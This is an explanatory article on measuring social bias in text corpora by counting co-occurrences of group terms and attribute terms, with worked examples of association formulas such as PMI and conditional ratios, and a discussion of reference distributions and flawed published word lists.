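# Measuring Social Bias in Text Corpora by Word-List Co-occurrence: Effects of Term Lists, Context Units and Counting Rules

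## What a word-list co-occurrence measure is

Word-list co-occurrence measures social bias in a text by counting how often words from two lists appear close together. One list has words that stand for a social group, such as "she" and "her" for women. The other has words whose link to that group is in question, such as occupations. If "nurse" appears near "she" and "her" much more often than near "he" and "his", the researcher concludes that the text associates nursing with women. Researchers have run such counts on encyclopaedias, film subtitles and the training data of language models.

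"Bias" here means an imbalance in the language, whether or not any single sentence is false or hostile. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the HELM test suite for language models, borrows the definition "a systematic asymmetry in language choice". Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, add that an imbalance means something only relative to a standard. They define social bias as the gap between the associations in a text and a reference distribution, which is the split that an analyst treats as "no bias". They let the reference be equal shares for every group, the make-up of the US workforce, or the data behind a model. If women appear in nine out of ten passages about nurses, the text is heavily biased relative to equal shares, but not biased at all relative to the workforce of a country where nine in ten nurses are women.

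### A count small enough to do by hand

The corpus is the text under study. It consists of tokens, or running words, so "the nurse thanked the nurse" has five tokens but only three different words. Group terms are the words that stand for a social group. Attribute terms are the words whose link to the group is in question, such as occupations, character traits, diseases or places. The context unit is the stretch of text within which two terms count as near each other. The researcher chooses it, and it may be a fixed number of words on either side of a term, a sentence, several sentences or a whole document. When a group term and an attribute term fall in the same context unit, they co-occur, and the program records a hit.

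Two very short documents are enough to show the procedure:

> Document 1: The nurse said she was tired. The doctor called his wife. He thanked the nurse.
>
> Document 2: She met the doctor and his nurse. The doctor smiled. Her shift was over.

In this example, the group terms are "she" and "her" for women and "he" and "his" for men, the attribute terms are "nurse" and "doctor", and the context unit is the sentence. Each sentence adds at most one hit for each pairing of occupation and group.

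| Sentence | Hits for "nurse" | Hits for "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse said she was tired. | female | none |
| The doctor called his wife. | none | male |
| He thanked the nurse. | male | none |
| She met the doctor and his nurse. | female, male | female, male |
| The doctor smiled. | none | none |
| Her shift was over. | none | none |
| Total | 2 female, 2 male | 1 female, 2 male |

On this count "nurse" is balanced and "doctor" leans male. Totals like these are not quite enough, though, because a word can collect male hits simply by appearing in a text that is full of men. The analyst therefore also records how often each group's terms occur without the attribute term. The result is a two-by-two table, here for "doctor":

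| | Sentences with "doctor" | Sentences without "doctor" | All sentences with these group terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| she, her | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| he, his | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Female and male terms each appear in three sentences, so their counts can be compared directly. If male terms had appeared in six sentences, two hits for "doctor" would have been the same rate as one in three, and the lean would have disappeared. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, build the same kind of table by counting words instead of sentences. One column holds the number of times the attribute words occur near each group's terms, and the other holds the number of times all remaining words do. From such a table, they calculated that "nurse" was about 3.7 times as likely to occur near female terms as near male terms in the English Wikipedia of 2014.

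HELM scores how often a group appears separately from what it appears next to. The first score, demographic representation, depends only on the number of group terms. The sample text has three female and three male terms, so it is balanced on this score, but "doctor" still leans male. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found the same pattern in about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and answers that the Allen Institute for AI used to fine-tune its language model OLMo 3. Female words outnumbered male words by 7.7%, but when a classifier labelled the gender attached to each mention of fifteen occupations, most of the occupations were predominantly male.

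Some of the hits in the sample text are doubtful. In "the doctor and his nurse", "his" most naturally refers to the doctor, so it is good evidence that the doctor is a man and no evidence about the nurse, but the program counts it as a male hit for "nurse". "He thanked the nurse" has the same problem. Keeping only the hits in which the group term refers to the person in the job would leave one female hit for "nurse" and two male hits for "doctor", a much more stereotyped pattern than the full count shows.

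Bommasani and Liang acknowledge that word matching is a substitute for human judgement. In their procedure, the analyst collects every context that mentions the occupation, judges whether the occupation is associated with a given group in each one, and adds up the results. Ideally a person would make these judgements, but that costs too much on a large corpus. HELM also notes that writers mark gender unevenly. Someone who assumes that nurses are women may write "nurse" for a woman and "male nurse" for a man, so the stereotype itself produces male matches.

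### One word, opposite meanings

Papers on the subject differ in their terminology, most of all in how they use "target". Bommasani and Liang use it for the occupation. Valentini and colleagues first used "target words" for "she" and "he" and "context words" for the occupations, then swapped the two labels in the revised version of the same paper, *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021).

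The terms "target" and "attribute" come from the Implicit Association Test in psychology, which times how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) applied them to text in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. In their occupation experiments, "programmer" and "nurse" are targets and "man" and "woman" are attributes. In their race experiments, first names typical of white and Black Americans are targets, and pleasant and unpleasant words are attributes. The social groups are therefore attributes in the first case and targets in the second. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, call all such lists "seeds". Anyone comparing papers should first check which list represents the social groups. "Group terms" and "attribute terms" are safer names because they do not depend on the direction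 of the comparison.

### Direct and indirect association

Counting hits captures only direct, or first-order, association, in which the two words appear together. Many studies of bias instead use word embeddings, which also reflect indirect association. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, often about 300, based on the words that appear near it, so words with similar surroundings get similar numbers. To measure bias, researchers compare the numbers for "nurse" with those for "she". Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, call this a second-order relation, since two words can have similar numbers merely because they share neighbours. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, they found that the neighbours that contributed most to the association between "nurse" and women were "midwife", "nurse", "matron",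 "nursing" and "Filipina", words that convey an occupation or a nationality along with gender or instead of it. The two approaches can also disagree about the direction of bias. According to *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts*, "evil" occurs more often near male terms in a corpus of film and television subtitles, yet an embedding measure places it on the female side, and that result is hard to trace to anything specific in the text. Embeddings do have an advantage when data are sparse, because they can draw on the evidence for a word's synonyms, whereas a direct count finds only the words on the list.

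### Who uses the method

Social scientists and humanities scholars use word-list co-occurrence measures to study texts for their own sake. Antoniak and Mimno describe researchers who want to compare bias across collections of social, political or literary interest. These collections can be small; one of Antoniak and Mimno's test corpora holds 8,888 *New York Times* articles from the spring of 2016. Valentini and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Gálvez, Tiffenberg and Altszyler, who used a measure of this family to track how films linked gender with intellectual ability over half a century. Still, only a minority of this work counts co-occurrences directly. Bommasani and Liang wrote in 2022 that, as far as they knew, neither social scientists nor builders of language datasets had widely adopted the existing measures for text, and much of the work that Antoniak and Mimno survey relies on embeddings.

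Interest has since grown in using the method to study language models' training data. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied Dolma, the corpus of about three trillion tokens from which the Allen Institute trained its first OLMo models. For each of 220 occupations, they drew 100,000 documents that mention it, split them into sentences and looked for gendered words in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female terms, led by "homemaker" at 84.8%. They then prompted OLMo to write about the same occupations, collected over three million responses and tallied the gendered words. The base model's texts leaned slightly further towards men than its training data did. Much of the method's appeal is that the same lists can be used on both the data and the output, though Thaler and colleagues changed the counting rule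 for the output by discarding every response that mixed male and female words. *SPAGBias* (2026) applies a sentence-level count to words for places rather than occupations, with fifteen words for women and fifteen for men.

A third group of users scores text written by models. HELM made such a measure one of its standard tests in 2022. For each profession on a long list, it counts the male and female words in all the model outputs that mention the profession. In the paper's worked example, three of four generated texts mention a mathematician. Those three contain three male words, two of them in the same text, and one female word, so the score for "mathematician" is calculated from a three-to-one split. Bommasani and Liang, whose measures HELM uses as defaults, reported that HELM had already been used to score more than 30 prominent models.

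*CLEVA* (2023), an evaluation platform for Chinese language models, adopted both of HELM's scores, and *FairLangProc* (2025) implements them in Python, with the attribute terms in an argument named "targetWords". *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) uses a variant that weights each group term and considers only a window of words around the attribute term. Surveys treat co-occurrence scores as standard. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) lists them among its "distribution metrics", and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still includes them.

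Word-list measures do not always suit text written by language models. Gadhia and colleagues decided against counting pronouns in stories written by OLMo 3 because 15.9% of the stories with a specified character gender were in the first person and contained no gendered pronouns. They instead asked another language model to infer the character's gender from names, titles and other cues, and its answer matched the specified gender in 90.5% of cases.

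### The choices an analyst has to make

Even the six-sentence example rested on a string of decisions. On a real corpus the analyst has to settle the following:

1. How do the counts become a single score, and what reference distribution stands for "no bias"?
2. Which words stand for each group? "Wife" in the second sentence refers to a woman as surely as "she" does, but it was not on the list.
3. Which occupations, traits or diseases go on the other list, and does a word such as "actress", which already names a gender, belong there?
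4. How much text counts as near: a window of a few words, a sentence, or the whole document?
5. What is one co-occurrence? A sentence with both "she" and "his" in it might count for both groups or, under an exclusive rule, for neither, and a word that appears twice might count once or twice.
6. How many times must a word occur before its score is worth reporting (the minimum count), and how large must a difference be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation?
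7. Which of these decisions should the analyst vary, to see whether the result survives?
8. What outside evidence, such as the judgement of human readers or official labour statistics, should the result agree with?

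## Turning counts into an association score

Raw counts and rates can suggest opposite associations when a corpus mentions men far more often than women. Suppose "lawyer" appears 300 times near male terms and 200 times near female terms. Male terms account for 60% of these co-occurrences, which suggests an association with men. But if the windows around male terms contain 3 million words in total and those around female terms contain 1 million, "lawyer" appears 100 times per million words near male terms and 200 times per million near female terms. Its rate is therefore twice as high near female terms.

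Both calculations are correct, but they disagree because they define a neutral word differently. In one, a neutral word has as many male co-occurrences as female ones, while in the other it occurs at the same rate around male terms as around female terms. Every association formula contains a choice of this kind, though papers do not always state it.

### Group shares and distances

The simplest score is the group share, the fraction of a word's co-occurrences that are with one group's terms. For "lawyer", the male share is 300 out of 500, or 60%. With two groups, the neutral value is usually 50%. The male share measures how often a reader of the corpus who sees a gendered word near "lawyer" sees a male one.

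Bommasani and Liang compute a single score in three steps. They first measure how strongly the word is linked to each group, which for text means counting the contexts that connect the two. They then divide each count by the total to get shares that add up to one. Finally, they measure how far these shares are from a reference distribution, by default using the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences. With equal shares as the reference, "lawyer" scores |0.4 − 0.5| + |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.2.

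For two groups with counts x and y, where x is the larger, the distance from equal shares simplifies to (x − y) / (x + y), which is 100 / 500 in this example. Many older measures subtract one group's association from the other's. Bommasani and Liang use the simplified formula to show that such measures are, up to scaling, special cases of their own measure.

The distance works for any number of groups, whereas a ratio can compare only two at a time. However, a word with 300 female and 200 male co-occurrences also scores 0.2, so the analyst still has to look at the shares to see which way the word leans. The maximum also depends on the number of groups, so a score for two genders and a score for three ethnic groups are not on the same scale. HELM's version, as *Bring Your Own Prompts* describes it, averages the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance, over all the attribute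 words. The paper gives the range of this score as 0 to 1, but against equal shares, a word that appears near only one of two groups scores 0.5, and a word that appears near only one of three groups scores 0.67.

### The conditional ratio

The conditional ratio corrects for the amount of text that surrounds each group. The analyst divides each group's co-occurrences by all the words in that group's contexts and compares the results:

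> p(lawyer | female) = 200 / 1,000,000 = 0.0002
>
> p(lawyer | male) = 300 / 3,000,000 = 0.0001
>
> conditional ratio = 0.0002 / 0.0001 = 2

The score is neutral at 1. It is the right measure for an analyst who wants to know whether lawyers come up at a higher rate in passages about women than in passages about men.

The conditional ratio equals the ratio of the co-occurrences, 200 to 300, divided by the ratio of the context words, 1 million to 3 million. It therefore also has a reference distribution, which is the corpus's own split between the groups. Women have 25% of the context words but 40% of the "lawyer" co-occurrences, so "lawyer" leans female.

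This correction hides differences in how often the groups appear overall. In a corpus where nine out of ten gendered words are male, every occupation could have nine male co-occurrences for each female one, and every conditional ratio would still be exactly 1. This is one reason to report the frequency of each group separately, as HELM does.

### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, comes from information theory, and Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks applied it to word pairs in 1990. It is the logarithm of how much more often two words appear together than they would if they were independent. For a group A and an attribute word w:

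> PMI(A, w) = log( p(A, w) / (p(A) × p(w)) )

For simplicity, we assume that the 4 million context words in the example are the whole corpus. "Lawyer" occurs 500 times, and a quarter of all context words are near female terms, so independence would give 125 co-occurrences with female terms and 375 with male terms. The actual female count is 200, which is 1.6 times the expected count, so the PMI is ln 1.6 ≈ 0.47. The actual male count is 300, which is 0.8 times the expected count, so the PMI is ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22.

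Valentini and colleagues define bias as the difference between the two PMIs, here 0.47 − (−0.22) = 0.69. They also show that this difference is the conditional ratio in another form. Dividing the joint probability p(A, w) by p(A) gives the conditional probability p(w | A), so

> PMI(A, w) = log( p(w | A) / p(w) )

Subtracting the same expression for group B gives

> PMI(A, w) − PMI(B, w) = log( p(w | A) / p(w) ) − log( p(w | B) / p(w) ) = log( p(w | A) / p(w | B) )

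The overall frequency of the word, p(w), cancels out, leaving the logarithm of the conditional ratio. The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical, so a word twice as likely near women scores 0.69 and a word twice as likely near men scores −0.69. Reversing the logarithm turns a score back into a ratio, so the score of 1.32 for "nurse" in Wikipedia means the word is about 3.7 times as likely near women. When the attribute word is rare in both groups' contexts, as it nearly always is, this ratio is very close to an odds ratio, which lets the analyst calculate confidence intervals.

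By the same algebra, a log ratio of group shares differs from a log conditional ratio by the logarithm of p(A) / p(B), which depends on the groups and not on the word. For "lawyer", the log ratio of the shares is log(200 / 300) = −0.41 and the log conditional ratio is 0.69. The gap of 1.10, which is the logarithm of 3, is the same for every word in the corpus. Within one corpus, both formulas therefore rank words in the same order from most female to most male and differ only in where zero lies.

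Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, compared association formulas on image labels, but the formulas need only counts, so they also apply to text. An image classifier had attached labels such as "bike" and "happiness" to photographs, and they ranked the labels by how much more strongly each was associated with "woman" than with "man". The PMI formula and a formula based on group shares produced the same top 100 labels and put more than 99% of label pairs in the same order.

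The two formulas no longer agree when the analyst compares corpora or counts how many words lean male, because a corpus with more mentions of men shifts the zero point of one formula but not the other.

### Normalised PMI and rare words

Ratios become extreme when counts are small. If a label appears with "woman" in nine images and with "man" in one, the ratio is nine to one, and one more image of a man would halve it. Aka and colleagues found that the 100 labels with the largest PMI differences each appeared in at most 10,551 images. The top 15 for women included "Dido Flip" (a hairstyle), "Treggings" and "Boho-chic". Subtracting the conditional probabilities instead of dividing them favored common labels. Each of the top 100 labels then appeared in at least 6,104 images, and "Happiness" and "Fashion" were near the top. This happens because the difference between 0.02 and 0.01 is a hundred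 times the difference between 0.0002 and 0.0001, though both pairs have a two-to-one ratio.

Normalised PMI is a compromise. It divides each PMI by the negative logarithm of a probability, usually the joint probability:

> normalised PMI(A, w) = PMI(A, w) / −log p(A, w)

The divisor is larger for rare pairs than for common ones, so it shrinks their scores more. For "lawyer" the normalised values are 0.047 for women and −0.023 for men, a difference of 0.071. The top 100 labels under this formula appeared in as few as 34 images and as many as 270,748. Hugging Face's *npmi.py*, a script that applies the measure to text, uses the same divisor. Aka and colleagues print their formulas without the minus sign, which would reverse the direction of every score, so an analyst who copies them should restore it.

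Aka and colleagues conclude that normalised PMI is the most useful of the formulas they compared. They argue that an audit should find common words as well as rare ones, which normalised PMI does. But they had no independent record of which labels were truly biased, so the result shows that the list is varied without showing whether the labels on it are biased.

When the two groups differ in frequency, normalising also divides their PMIs by different amounts, so a word with identical PMIs for both groups no longer scores zero. If the PMI is 1 for both, and the joint probability is 1 in 100,000 for women and 3 in 100,000 for men, the normalised values are 0.087 and 0.096, a slight lean towards men. Dividing both PMIs by −log p(w) instead avoids this, because the divisor is then the same for both groups.

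### Zero counts and smoothing

A word that never appears near one of the groups has no usable ratio, because the calculation requires dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* deals with this by adding a small value to every co-occurrence count in the corpus, a technique called smoothing. The size of that value hardly matters for "lawyer", but it can determine the result for rare words. Suppose a word appears three times near female terms and never near male terms, and both groups have the same number of context words. Adding 1 to each count gives a ratio of 4 to 1, adding 0.1 gives 31 to 1, and adding 0.01 gives 301 to 1.

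When the groups differ in size, smoothing can also bias the scores of rare words towards the smaller group, because adding the same value to both counts pulls them towards equal counts rather than equal rates. In the corpus with 3 million male and 1 million female context words, a word that appears near neither group would have the same small count for both. After division by the context totals, it would seem about three times as likely near women. An analyst can prevent this by adding values in proportion to each group's total.

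Another common remedy is positive PMI, which replaces every negative PMI with zero. This solves the problem of zero counts but also changes other scores. "Lawyer" has a PMI of −0.22 with men, which becomes 0, so the difference between the groups falls from 0.69 to 0.47. Another variant first subtracts a constant from every PMI. If that constant is 0.69 or more, both values for "lawyer" become zero and the word looks neutral.

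Many related words never appear close together, even in a large corpus. *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (Rekabsaz, West and colleagues, 2018), the revised version of their paper on first-order association, fills these gaps in the counts with a trained model, word2vec's skip-gram, which is a standard way of making embeddings. Skip-gram gives each word two lists of numbers, one for the word as the centre of a window and one for the word as a neighbour. Training adjusts the numbers until they separate word pairs that occur in the corpus from pairs drawn at random.

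To score "nurse" with "she", Rekabsaz and colleagues multiply the centre list for "nurse" by the neighbour list for "she", entry by entry, and add up the products. A standard function converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the pair is genuine. They average these values over 28 female words and subtract the average for 28 male words. The score uses only the pairing of the occupation with each gender word, so it does not directly count shared neighbours such as "midwife", whereas comparing embeddings does.

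This score is closely related to PMI. Rekabsaz and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg that skip-gram implicitly approximates PMI minus the logarithm of k, where k is the number of random pairs for each real pair. If a pair occurs r times as often as chance would predict, the estimated probability is therefore roughly r / (r + k). If we treat each group as a single word and set k to 5, "lawyer" gets 1.6 / 6.6 = 0.24 for women and 0.8 / 5.8 = 0.14 for men, a difference of 0.10. The difference is still zero when the PMIs are equal, but its size now depends on the strength of the associations as well as their ratio. A word that occurs with women at 0.2 times the chance rate and with men at 0.1 times has the same two-to-one ratio as "lawyer" but a difference of only 0.02.

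Averaging over the group terms instead of pooling them also changes the result. Valentini and colleagues pool their lists, so "she" counts for far more than "daughter" because it is more frequent. Rekabsaz and colleagues average over the terms, which gives both words the same weight.

Smoothing brought a modest improvement on a test that compared the scores with the percentage of women in each occupation. On 96 occupations from the US census, the rank correlation was 0.57 for plain PMI, 0.64 for positive PMI and 0.67 for the smoothed skip-gram score. With GloVe, another embedding method, smoothing raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.42 on the census set and from 0.38 to 0.56 on a second set of 40 occupations. However, smoothed scores are less transparent, since no one can trace them back to particular passages. Valentini and colleagues describe the skip-gram score as a smoothed version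 of shifted PMI. They defend plain PMI on the grounds that it is easier to interpret and comes with confidence intervals.

### A formula that corrects twice

Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, proposed one of the most widely reused scores in this field. They compare how likely a word is in the context of female and male terms, and they state that zero means a perfectly neutral word. The formula as printed does not have this property. With simpler symbols, it reads:

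> P(w | g) = ( c(w, g) / K(g) ) ÷ ( c(g) / N )
>
> score(w) = log( P(w | f) / P(w | m) )

Here c(w, g) is the number of times the word w appears near terms for gender g, K(g) is the total number of context words near those terms, c(g) is the number of times the terms themselves occur, and N is the number of words in the corpus. The part in the first pair of brackets is already the conditional probability. The formula then divides it by the frequency of the gender terms, which corrects for the size of the group a second time. Inserting the first line into the second, N cancels and the score splits into two parts:

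> score(w) = log( (c(w, f) / K(f)) / (c(w, m) / K(m)) ) + log( c(m) / c(f) )

The first part is the log conditional ratio. The second is the logarithm of male frequency over female frequency, which adds the same amount to every word's score. A word that is equally likely near both genders therefore scores log(c(m) / c(f)), which is zero only if male and female terms are equally frequent.

In the "lawyer" corpus, suppose that male terms are three times as frequent as female terms, as they would be with windows of a fixed size. Positive scores lean female:

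| Score | "Lawyer" | A word equally likely near both genders |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio of the raw counts | −0.41 | −1.10 |
| Log conditional ratio | 0.69 | 0 |
| Bordia and Bowman's score as printed | 1.79 | 1.10 |

Raw counts shift every word's score toward male by log 3, and the printed formula shifts it toward female by the same amount. With the printed formula, a word scores zero only if it is three times as likely to appear near male terms as near female terms.

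A thought experiment in the paper leads to the same conclusion. Bordia and Bowman note that with an infinite context, "doctor" and "nurse" would co-occur equally with both genders and should score zero. Every occurrence of "doctor" would then pair with every gendered term in the corpus, so c(doctor, f) would be the frequency of "doctor" times the frequency of female terms, and likewise for male terms. The conditional probabilities would be identical, but the printed formula would again give log(c(m) / c(f)).

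One possible explanation is that the printed formula mixes two correct ones. PMI also divides by the group's frequency, but it starts from the joint probability, which is not yet corrected for the group's size. Whether the published scores contain the shift depends on the code Bordia and Bowman released, not on the printed formula.

Bordia and Bowman summarise the bias of a corpus as the average absolute score of its words. This was 0.83 for the Penn Treebank, a collection that includes news articles, 0.80 for the Wikipedia sample WikiText-2 and 0.72 for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The Penn Treebank also has the largest surplus of male words and the CNN and Daily Mail articles the smallest, so if the scores shift by an amount that grows with the surplus, the shift could contribute to this order. The standard deviation of the scores is a safer measure because it does not change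 when the same number is added to all of them. It is 1.00 for both the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, and 0.94 for the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

Later users have mostly simplified the formula. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* prints it as log( P(w | A) / P(w | B) ), which is the ordinary log conditional ratio if P has its usual meaning. The documentation of langfair, a Python library from CVS Health, describes its score as a ratio of conditional probabilities and credits Bordia and Bowman. *Bring Your Own Prompts*, the paper that introduces langfair, averages the log ratios over the word list without taking absolute values, so opposite biases can cancel out. If "nurse" scores 1.3 and "engineer" scores −1.3, their average is zero, the value the paper associates with the greatest fairness. The library can also return each word's score separately, which avoids the problem.

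### Raw and conditional scores on the same text

Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, report both a raw and a conditional score. The raw score is the average absolute value of log( c(w, m) / c(w, f) ) over all gender-neutral words. The conditional score first divides each count once by the frequency of that gender's terms. They also report the ratio of male to female words in the text, and note that a surplus of one gender can itself be a form of bias.

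They trained a small language model on Daily Mail articles, generated 10,000 documents of 500 words, and repeated the procedure with several methods for reducing bias. One of these was Bordia and Bowman's, which changes the model's embeddings during training. The two scores disagree about whether it worked:

| Text | Raw score | Conditional score | Male words per female word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without bias reduction | 0.531 | 0.282 | 1.415 |
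| Model with Bordia and Bowman's method | 0.381 | 0.329 | 1.028 |

The raw score fell by 28%, which on its own would have looked like a success, but the conditional score rose by 17%. The last column suggests that this happened because the method made the numbers of male and female words almost equal, which removed much of the raw imbalance, while individual words became more closely tied to one gender or the other.

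Under the paper's definitions, a text's raw and conditional scores can differ by at most the logarithm of the male-to-female ratio. For the second row, that limit is about 0.03, but the published scores differ by 0.05. At least one of the counts must therefore follow a slightly different rule from the published one, so the exact figures need some caution.

### Choosing the reference distribution

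No calculation can establish which distribution counts as unbiased. Bommasani and Liang call this a normative choice, meaning a judgement about how things ought to be or what they ought to be compared with, and they require the analyst to state it. The "lawyer" counts give a different result for each reference:

| Reference distribution | Women's share in the reference | L1 distance | Direction |
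|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.2 | male |
| A workforce in which 40% of lawyers are women | 40% | 0 | none |
| All context words in the corpus | 25% | 0.3 | female |

Equal shares reflect the ideal that an occupation's name should not suggest a gender. They need no outside data, so they also work for traits such as "evil", for which no official statistics exist. HELM uses them. The main objection is that an accurate text can count as biased, as in the earlier example of nursing. The ideal is also harder to defend for groups not defined by gender. Bommasani and Liang test their measures for White, Hispanic and Asian people as well as for two genders, and few would expect a text about the United States to mention the three groups equally often.

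Using labour statistics as the baseline separates imbalance the text adds from imbalance that already exists in the world. If 90% of nurses are women and 98% of the co-occurrences for "nurse" are female, the text exaggerates a real imbalance. A baseline of equal shares cannot distinguish that exaggeration from the imbalance itself. But when measured against labour statistics, a text that exactly reproduces the existing job market has no bias, even if discrimination helped to shape that market. The statistics are also tied to a place and a time. Rekabsaz and colleagues compared Wikipedia, which covers lawyers and nurses of many countries and centuries, with American figures, including census data for 2015. Their two sets of statistics cover only 96 and 40 of the 496 occupations on their list.

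Researchers also use these figures in conflicting ways. In an earlier draft of their paper, Rekabsaz and colleagues assume that gender bias in text reflects the real distribution of jobs, and they judge a measure by how well it matches the statistics. Under that assumption, a gap between text and workforce is a measurement error. An analyst who uses the same statistics as a reference assumes instead that text may depart from reality, and treats the gap as a finding.

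Another corpus is the natural reference for measuring what a process has changed. Bommasani and Liang give the example of a translation model that reproduces the properties of its training data exactly. The model is unbiased relative to the data but may be heavily biased relative to society. With the training data as the reference, an analyst can tell whether a model amplifies the associations it learned, but not whether those associations were acceptable.

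Even with this reference, the result depends on the choice of score and words. Bordia and Bowman fitted a line that predicts each word's score in the generated text from its score in the training text. For their model of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the slope was 0.22, so the model weakened the associations. The average absolute score also fell, from 0.72 to 0.51. Qian and colleagues, who trained their model on Daily Mail articles, found that it strengthened the associations, with the conditional score rising from 0.213 in the training text to 0.282 in the output. The two studies used different models and samples. They also counted different words, since Qian and colleagues left out any word with 20 or fewer gendered co-occurrences. Random error in the training scores flattens the slope, and random error in the output scores inflates their average absolute value, which makes the comparison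 harder.

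## Choosing the words that stand for a social group

Every formula in the previous section uses counts that depend on the group terms. Most analysts take their lists of group terms from earlier papers, psychology tests, census tables or dictionaries, and the source affects the result.

### Where the lists come from

Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on bias measurement. The lists cover groups as well as attributes, and some come from papers that count words directly. The longest has 1,460 words. Where they could trace a list's origin, they recorded it, and many papers turned out to combine several sources:

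| Source | Papers (of 18) | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus under study | 7 | the most frequent identity terms in a Wikipedia corpus | unsuitable words get in unless someone cleans the list |
| Earlier research on bias | 7 | lists from well-known embedding papers | a word may be rare in the new corpus or mean something else there |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 | first names from the Implicit Association Test | the original validation did not cover the new corpus |
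| The researchers' own selection | 5 | identity terms chosen for a study of Twitter | the researchers' own social biases |
| Dictionaries and other lexical resources | 3 | ready-made lists of positive and negative words | a word list that works in one domain may fail in another |
| Crowd workers | 2 | ratings that online workers gave to candidate words | popular stereotypes enter the list |
| Government population data | 2 | names and occupations from the US census | American categories, applied to text from elsewhere |

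No source of group words is best for every purpose. Words taken from the corpus are certain to occur in it, but they may have unwanted associations. First names from a psychology test may not occur in the corpus at all. Census names come with official figures, but those figures describe the United States, while Wikipedia's contributors live all over the world.

In more recent studies, specialists have helped choose the terms. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) studied how online text links diseases with race and gender. They compiled their lists by hand from the headings of PubMed, the main index of medical research, and from terms that clinicians on the team suggested. In the follow-up study, *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) adapted their group terms from HolisticBias, an existing collection of words for describing people. Two physicians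 revised the lists, and a cultural anthropologist proofread and expanded them.

Another recent source is Wikidata, a structured database and sister project of Wikipedia. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, used it to find mentions of gender and regional origin in web pages. They matched words for nationalities and gender identities directly. For people's names, they used a name-recognition program, looked each person up in Wikidata and recorded the person's gender and country of birth. This method relies on the database's record of one person, whereas a list of typical names relies on a guess about everyone who has that name. However, most people have no Wikidata entry, so the method favours famous people.

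### Faults in the published lists

Some of the lists that Antoniak and Mimno collected do not represent their intended groups. One paper's list for Asian people consists of "asian" three times, "asia" twice and "china". The matching list for white people is "caucasian" twice, "white", "america" twice and "europe". A direct count with this list would treat every mention of America as a mention of white people. The same paper also has two lists of "roles". The Black list is "slave", "musician", "runner", "criminal" and "homeless", and the white list includes "manager", "executive" and "redneck". An analyst who used these as group terms would be assuming the stereotypes that the measurement is meant to detect.

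Surname lists drawn from census data can be nearly identical for different groups. A 2018 paper used 20 common surnames for Black Americans and 20 for white Americans. The lists share 19 names and differ only in that the Black list has "Howard" and the white list has "Nelson". As noted in the paper, census surnames cannot separate some racial categories.

Attribute lists have similar problems. A crowd-sourced list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so it will be associated with words for women in almost any text. A widely used list of unpleasant words includes "cancer", which may appear more often near words for one group simply because that group has more cancer.

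The lists were also often poorly documented. In more than one project, different sources gave contradictory versions of the lists, and in one case Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list.

### How much the list matters for embeddings

Antoniak and Mimno then tested how much the choice of list changes a result. All their experiments use embeddings, so their numbers do not apply directly to co-occurrence counts. They trained embeddings on three collections: *New York Times* articles from 2016, 28,472 Wikipedia articles with 99 million words, and Goodreads book reviews (197,000 of romance novels and 136,000 of history and biography). They trained each model 20 times on random resamples of the documents, and repeated some tests on a large model that Google had already trained on news.

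Antoniak and Mimno consider a scholar who wants to know whether reviewers portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They took six published "female" lists and measured how close each one was to a set of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results in the romance reviews, but the results varied widely in the history and biography reviews. With some lists the difference between the genres was not significant, and with others it was much larger, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which paper's list they used.

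A second test measured how well embeddings separate the two lists in a pair. It ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction that runs from one list to the other and compared the average ranks of the two lists. The resulting score, called coherence, runs from 0 to 1. On the Wikipedia articles, female and male family words and pronouns scored 0.909. The Black and white surnames scored 0.050, as expected for nearly identical lists. However, the lists with "america" and "china" scored 0.910, so a high score shows that two lists differ but not that they represent the right groups.

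Antoniak and Mimno also tested the order of the words. One popular embedding method pairs each female word with a male one, such as "she" with "he", and looks for a single direction that accounts for most of the differences between them. One direction dominated with the usual pairs, but none did when the pairs were shuffled so that, for example, "daughter" went with "he". For words about wealth and poverty, shuffled pairs gave a stronger direction than the intended pairs, such as "richest" and "poorest". Shuffling lists of names made no significant difference.

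Finally, they generated many artificial lists of related nouns and found that the method works less well when the two lists are similar in meaning. The correlation between the lists' similarity and the share of the variation that the main direction explained was −0.67.

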